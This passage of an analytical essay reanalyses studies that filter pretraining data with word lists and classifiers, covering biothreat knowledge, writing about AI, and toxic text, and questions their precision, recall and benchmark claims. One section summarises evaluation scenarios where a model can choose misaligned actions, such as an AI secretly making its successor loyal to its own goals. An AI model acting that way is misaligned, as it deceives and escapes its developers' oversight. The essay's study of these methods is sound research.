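The filter flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, so it would flag a travel clinic's page on Zika that mentioned both microcephaly and *Aedes albopictus*. The sample also contains "bioinformatics", the name of a whole field, and "coronaviruses", even though the researchers had told the model to avoid "coronavirus".

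The second step has the same weakness as the crowd check for Empath's categories, because a term such as "inactivated vaccine" can be relevant to biological risks without being a good sign that a page is about them.

### What the test scores measure

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of labelled documents. The last row of this table is calculated from the other figures.

| | First test set | With web pages added |
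|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Precision | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| Other documents flagged | 53% | 69% |

Neither precision figure holds for the open web. In the first set, 43% of the documents were on target, a far higher share than in any crawl. Most of the others were biology papers or texts based on them, and more than half of these contained two listed terms, which few ordinary web pages do. The web's lower share of on-target pages reduces precision, but a smaller share of its off-target pages contain two listed terms, which increases it. The 58% could therefore be too high or too low.

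For the harder set, the researchers added 7,664 web pages that Llama had labelled, 1,027 of them as on target. They took all of these pages from those the word list had already flagged, so the reported scores include about 1,027 more correct flags and about 6,637 more wrong ones. The 44% precision therefore depends on how many flagged pages the researchers chose to add. If they had added all of the roughly 75,000 web pages that Llama labelled for the project, precision would have been about 20%.

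For the same reason, the web pages could not show what the list missed. The 98% recall was measured on the research papers and on versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The rewritten versions made up three quarters of the target documents in the first set. The model was told to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, which made them easy for a word list to catch. A web page that explained the same facts in plain English might contain no listed term.

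Llama labeled about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged pages as on target, which gives a rough estimate of 11% for the list's precision on web pages. The true share may be lower, since the researchers had instructed it to count borderline cases as on target. The list alone removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. If its precision there was also 11%, more than 30 million of the removed documents were off target.

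### The classifier as a second stage

O'Brien and colleagues also trained a classifier to check the documents that the list had flagged. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including most of the web pages that Llama had judged. The classifier estimates the probability that each chunk of a document contains the targeted content, and removes the document if the probability for any chunk exceeds a threshold. They tried two thresholds.

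| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Final-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only about one in nine of the pretraining documents that the list had flagged. This is close to the 11% estimate but does not independently confirm it, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

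The researchers used the much lower threshold of 0.0105 for their main experiments. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, this threshold would suit someone who considered missing a target document about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. At this threshold, many harmless documents failed both stages, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The list must have flagged all three, since the classifier only saw flagged documents, but O'Brien and colleagues do not say which terms matched.

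This order also limits recall, because the classifier never sees documents that the list misses, but it saves computation. Running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the model. If the other documents were of similar length, checking all of them would have taken about 2.6%. That is still a small share, so a developer worried about documents without listed terms could skip the list and run the classifier on everything.

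### What the biology models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text to replace what the filter had removed. The last column of the table is for a model whose developers used the classifier at 0.0105 throughout training.

| Test | Unfiltered | Word list | Word list, then classifier |
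|---|---|---|---|
| Target questions, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 35.25% |
| Target questions, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25.74% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 43.91% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 78.35% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 51.81% |
| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.41% |
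| Average of the four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |

On the multiple-choice version of the target questions, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the model trained on data filtered with the word list alone scored 35%. In the second version of the test, the model never sees the four options together, which makes it harder to work out the answer by comparing them. Both filtered models scored about the same as guessing on that version.

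The researchers tried to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. On the full set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. This left 868 for the multiple-choice test. They also checked whether a filtered model was simply less used to the format by training it and the unfiltered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice texts. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained. Although filtered models lacked the facts, they could still answer questions about weapons-related biology when given a passage containing the answer.

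The difference between 35.37% and 35.25% is one question out of 868. In the final training stage, the classifier restored nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged, with no measurable effect on the knowledge the filter targeted. Much of the list's filtering was therefore unnecessary. The researchers also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5 but left it out of their comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether removing just 0.94% of pretraining documents would have been enough.

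### Did over-removal do any harm?

The general scores changed little. With the list alone, the average fell by half a point. With the classifier added, it was 1.3 points higher than without any filter, but this is weak evidence that filtering helped. Most of the increase came from LAMBADA, on which the four filtered models scored from 47% to 54%. Practice on multiple-choice questions also raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points, although LAMBADA has a different format. Only one model was reported for each combination of filters, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

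MMLU scores are weak evidence that word-list filtering harmed performance. The two models filtered with the list alone in the final stage scored about 43.2%, compared with 43.9% and 44.8% for the two that also had the classifier in that stage, and 44.9% for the unfiltered model. The final stage contained many academic papers, so over-removal could matter more there.

An average over many subjects can also hide a large loss in a few of them. If scores fell by 20 points in five of MMLU's 57 subjects and did not change in the rest, the MMLU score would fall by less than two points and the average of the four tests by less than half a point. The list-only model's results are compatible with such a loss. O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap with the target. They did not specifically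 test the everyday knowledge most at risk from this list, such as how to treat HIV or avoid tick-borne disease.

### A list of names beside a classifier

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute scored each document by how densely names from a list occurred in it. The researchers left this method out of their accuracy comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

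In their training experiments, Chen and colleagues used the list only alongside a classifier, and either could flag a document, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a document only if it failed both checks. Adding the list did not consistently improve on the classifier alone, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing the listed names. They did not report a model filtered with the list alone, so their study lacks the usual string-matching baseline.

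Their classifier alone reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the classifier removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. In the biology study, the word list removed about 42% of the model's lead over guessing on a multiple-choice test. We can't conclude that the list was the better filter, because the two teams used different models, training data and questions.

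Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test scores can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on documents written by a language model for the test. When they added it as a second check on real pretraining documents, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect the artificial test documents differed too much from real ones. The rewritten papers used to test the biology list may have the same problem.

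### A hand-made list for writing about AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining*, which O'Brien also worked on, studied a tendency by testing whether a model that had read less about dangerous AI would choose better actions when addressed as an AI.

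The handwritten list had 685 entries. A single match with any of 221 entries was enough to remove a document, as in C4. These entries included fictional machines such as "Skynet", the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The filter also removed documents that contained both at least one of 128 terms for intelligent beings or machines, such as "robot", and at least one of 336 other terms, most of them negative, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

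The two terms could be anywhere in the document, so the filter would remove a review of a robot lawnmower that warned of dangerous blades. It would also remove a report on a robot football match, because "goals" was one of the 336 terms. Unless the search pattern made an exception, "transformer" would remove pages about electricity substations. The filter removed 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in the next training stage, including text on science, software, ecology and government. The researchers considered the list too imprecise for a production model, but they used it because they wanted to be confident that little of the target text remained.

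Their evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people or otherwise misbehaving. The list had to catch those 230, and they measured its recall on the same 230. They describe no separate test set. Adding words until a list catches every example can bring recall to 100% on those examples without showing how well the list works on new ones.

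The choice of documents made this worse. Many came from a search for web pages containing science-fiction terms. Others came from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and from a collection of AI safety writing. Such documents are likely to contain the obvious words. A story could feature a menacing ship's computer without using a word such as "robot" or "AI". The sample might not have included such a story, and the list might miss it. The biology list was at least tested on papers that had not been used to write it.

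### From 45% to 31%

The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the filtered text and compared it with one trained on unfiltered text. They gave both models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. Another language model had written the scenarios from texts on AI safety, 2,671 from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals.

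| Model | Misaligned answers, article scenarios | Misaligned answers, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with the word list | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, with the same additions | 4% | 4% |

Filtering with the word list made a clear difference, but adding text about well-behaved AI made a much larger one, even though the added text was only about 1% of the training data. The researchers generated this text to match the article scenarios, but it worked just as well on the textbook scenarios, for which they wrote none. With this text included, filtering improved the result by only a few more points.

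After further training to make the models follow instructions safely, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the article scenarios shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on how the researchers introduced the model to its role. Average scores on general ability tests were almost the same, at 0.48 with filtering and 0.49 without.

Several things make the 14-point fall hard to interpret. A model that guessed would give the misaligned answer half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to guessing. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Because the researchers presented each pair of options in both orders, this habit pulls a score towards 50%. Suppose a model would otherwise give 31% misaligned answers but ignores the content and picks the first option in a fifth of cases. Its score would be

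0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%.

A habit of that strength would account for about 4 of the 14 points. It would have to be far stronger to account for all of them.

The list removed neutral writing about AI as well as alarming writing. The result could mean that stories of hostile machines make a model behave worse, or that a model with little information about what an AI is defaults to general human norms of behavior. A personality test gives the second explanation some support. Before the further training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The researchers think it had learned too little about how an AI should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance. Separating the explanations would have required another model, trained with the alarming text but without the neutral text. The researchers also trained only one model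 per condition because of the cost.

### An early test with explicit words and slurs

An older experiment, reported in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), is the closest of these to a test of an adult word list. Researchers at the AI company Cohere were developing a method meant to improve on word lists. They wrote short statements of views they wanted to filter out, such as racist claims, and used a language model to calculate how probable each statement was as a continuation of a web page. They removed pages where a statement was a likely continuation, because those pages probably expressed similar views.

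Before applying this method, the researchers used a list of explicit words and racial slurs to remove documents. They adapted this list from a public list of bad words by taking out terms such as "asian" and "canadian" that only identify people. They trained one model on text filtered with the list alone, which allows a direct comparison. All three models in the table had 355 million parameters.

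| Training text | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity on lm1b | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.0% | 41.3 | 0.93 |
| Word list | 62.2% | 46.7 | 0.88 |
| Word list, then the new method | 67.5% | 43.5 | 0.78 |

The word list made the model's output slightly less toxic, as scored by Google's Perspective, but made its predictions worse. Ngo and colleagues found that 2.3% of the test sentences in lm1b, a large collection of news sentences, contained a listed word, and wondered whether this explained the worse predictions. They trained two smaller models, one with the list and one without, and removed the sentences and passages with listed words from both tests. The filtered model still did worse by about the same amount.

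The size of the loss is doubtful, though. The new method removed a further 3.7% of the text that the list had left, yet the model trained on what remained scored five points higher on LAMBADA. Four other models, each trained on text filtered with the list and a single statement, scored between 67% and 69%. Removing a little more text is unlikely to raise the score that much, so the 62.2% may be largely due to chance in one training run. The higher perplexity is more convincing evidence of a loss, because every model trained on text filtered with the list did worse on lm1b than the unfiltered model of the same size.

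The list in this experiment contained slurs as well as sexual words, so the results do not isolate the effect of filtering sexual words. The "unfiltered" text included C4, which Google's team had already filtered with the Shutterstock list, so the comparison measures what a second list adds. Ngo and colleagues do not report how much text the second list removed.

None of these four studies isolates the effect of an adult word list on a trained model. The comparisons for C4 and FLUX don't either, because their developers changed other rules at the same time. Researchers could come fairly close to isolating it with the two versions of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published, which differ only in whether the Shutterstock list was applied. They would need to train several models on each version and test them on subjects such as contraception and sexual health as well as on general ability. To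 separate the effect of filtering sexual words from that of filtering slurs, they would also have to split the list and filter the corpus again with each part.
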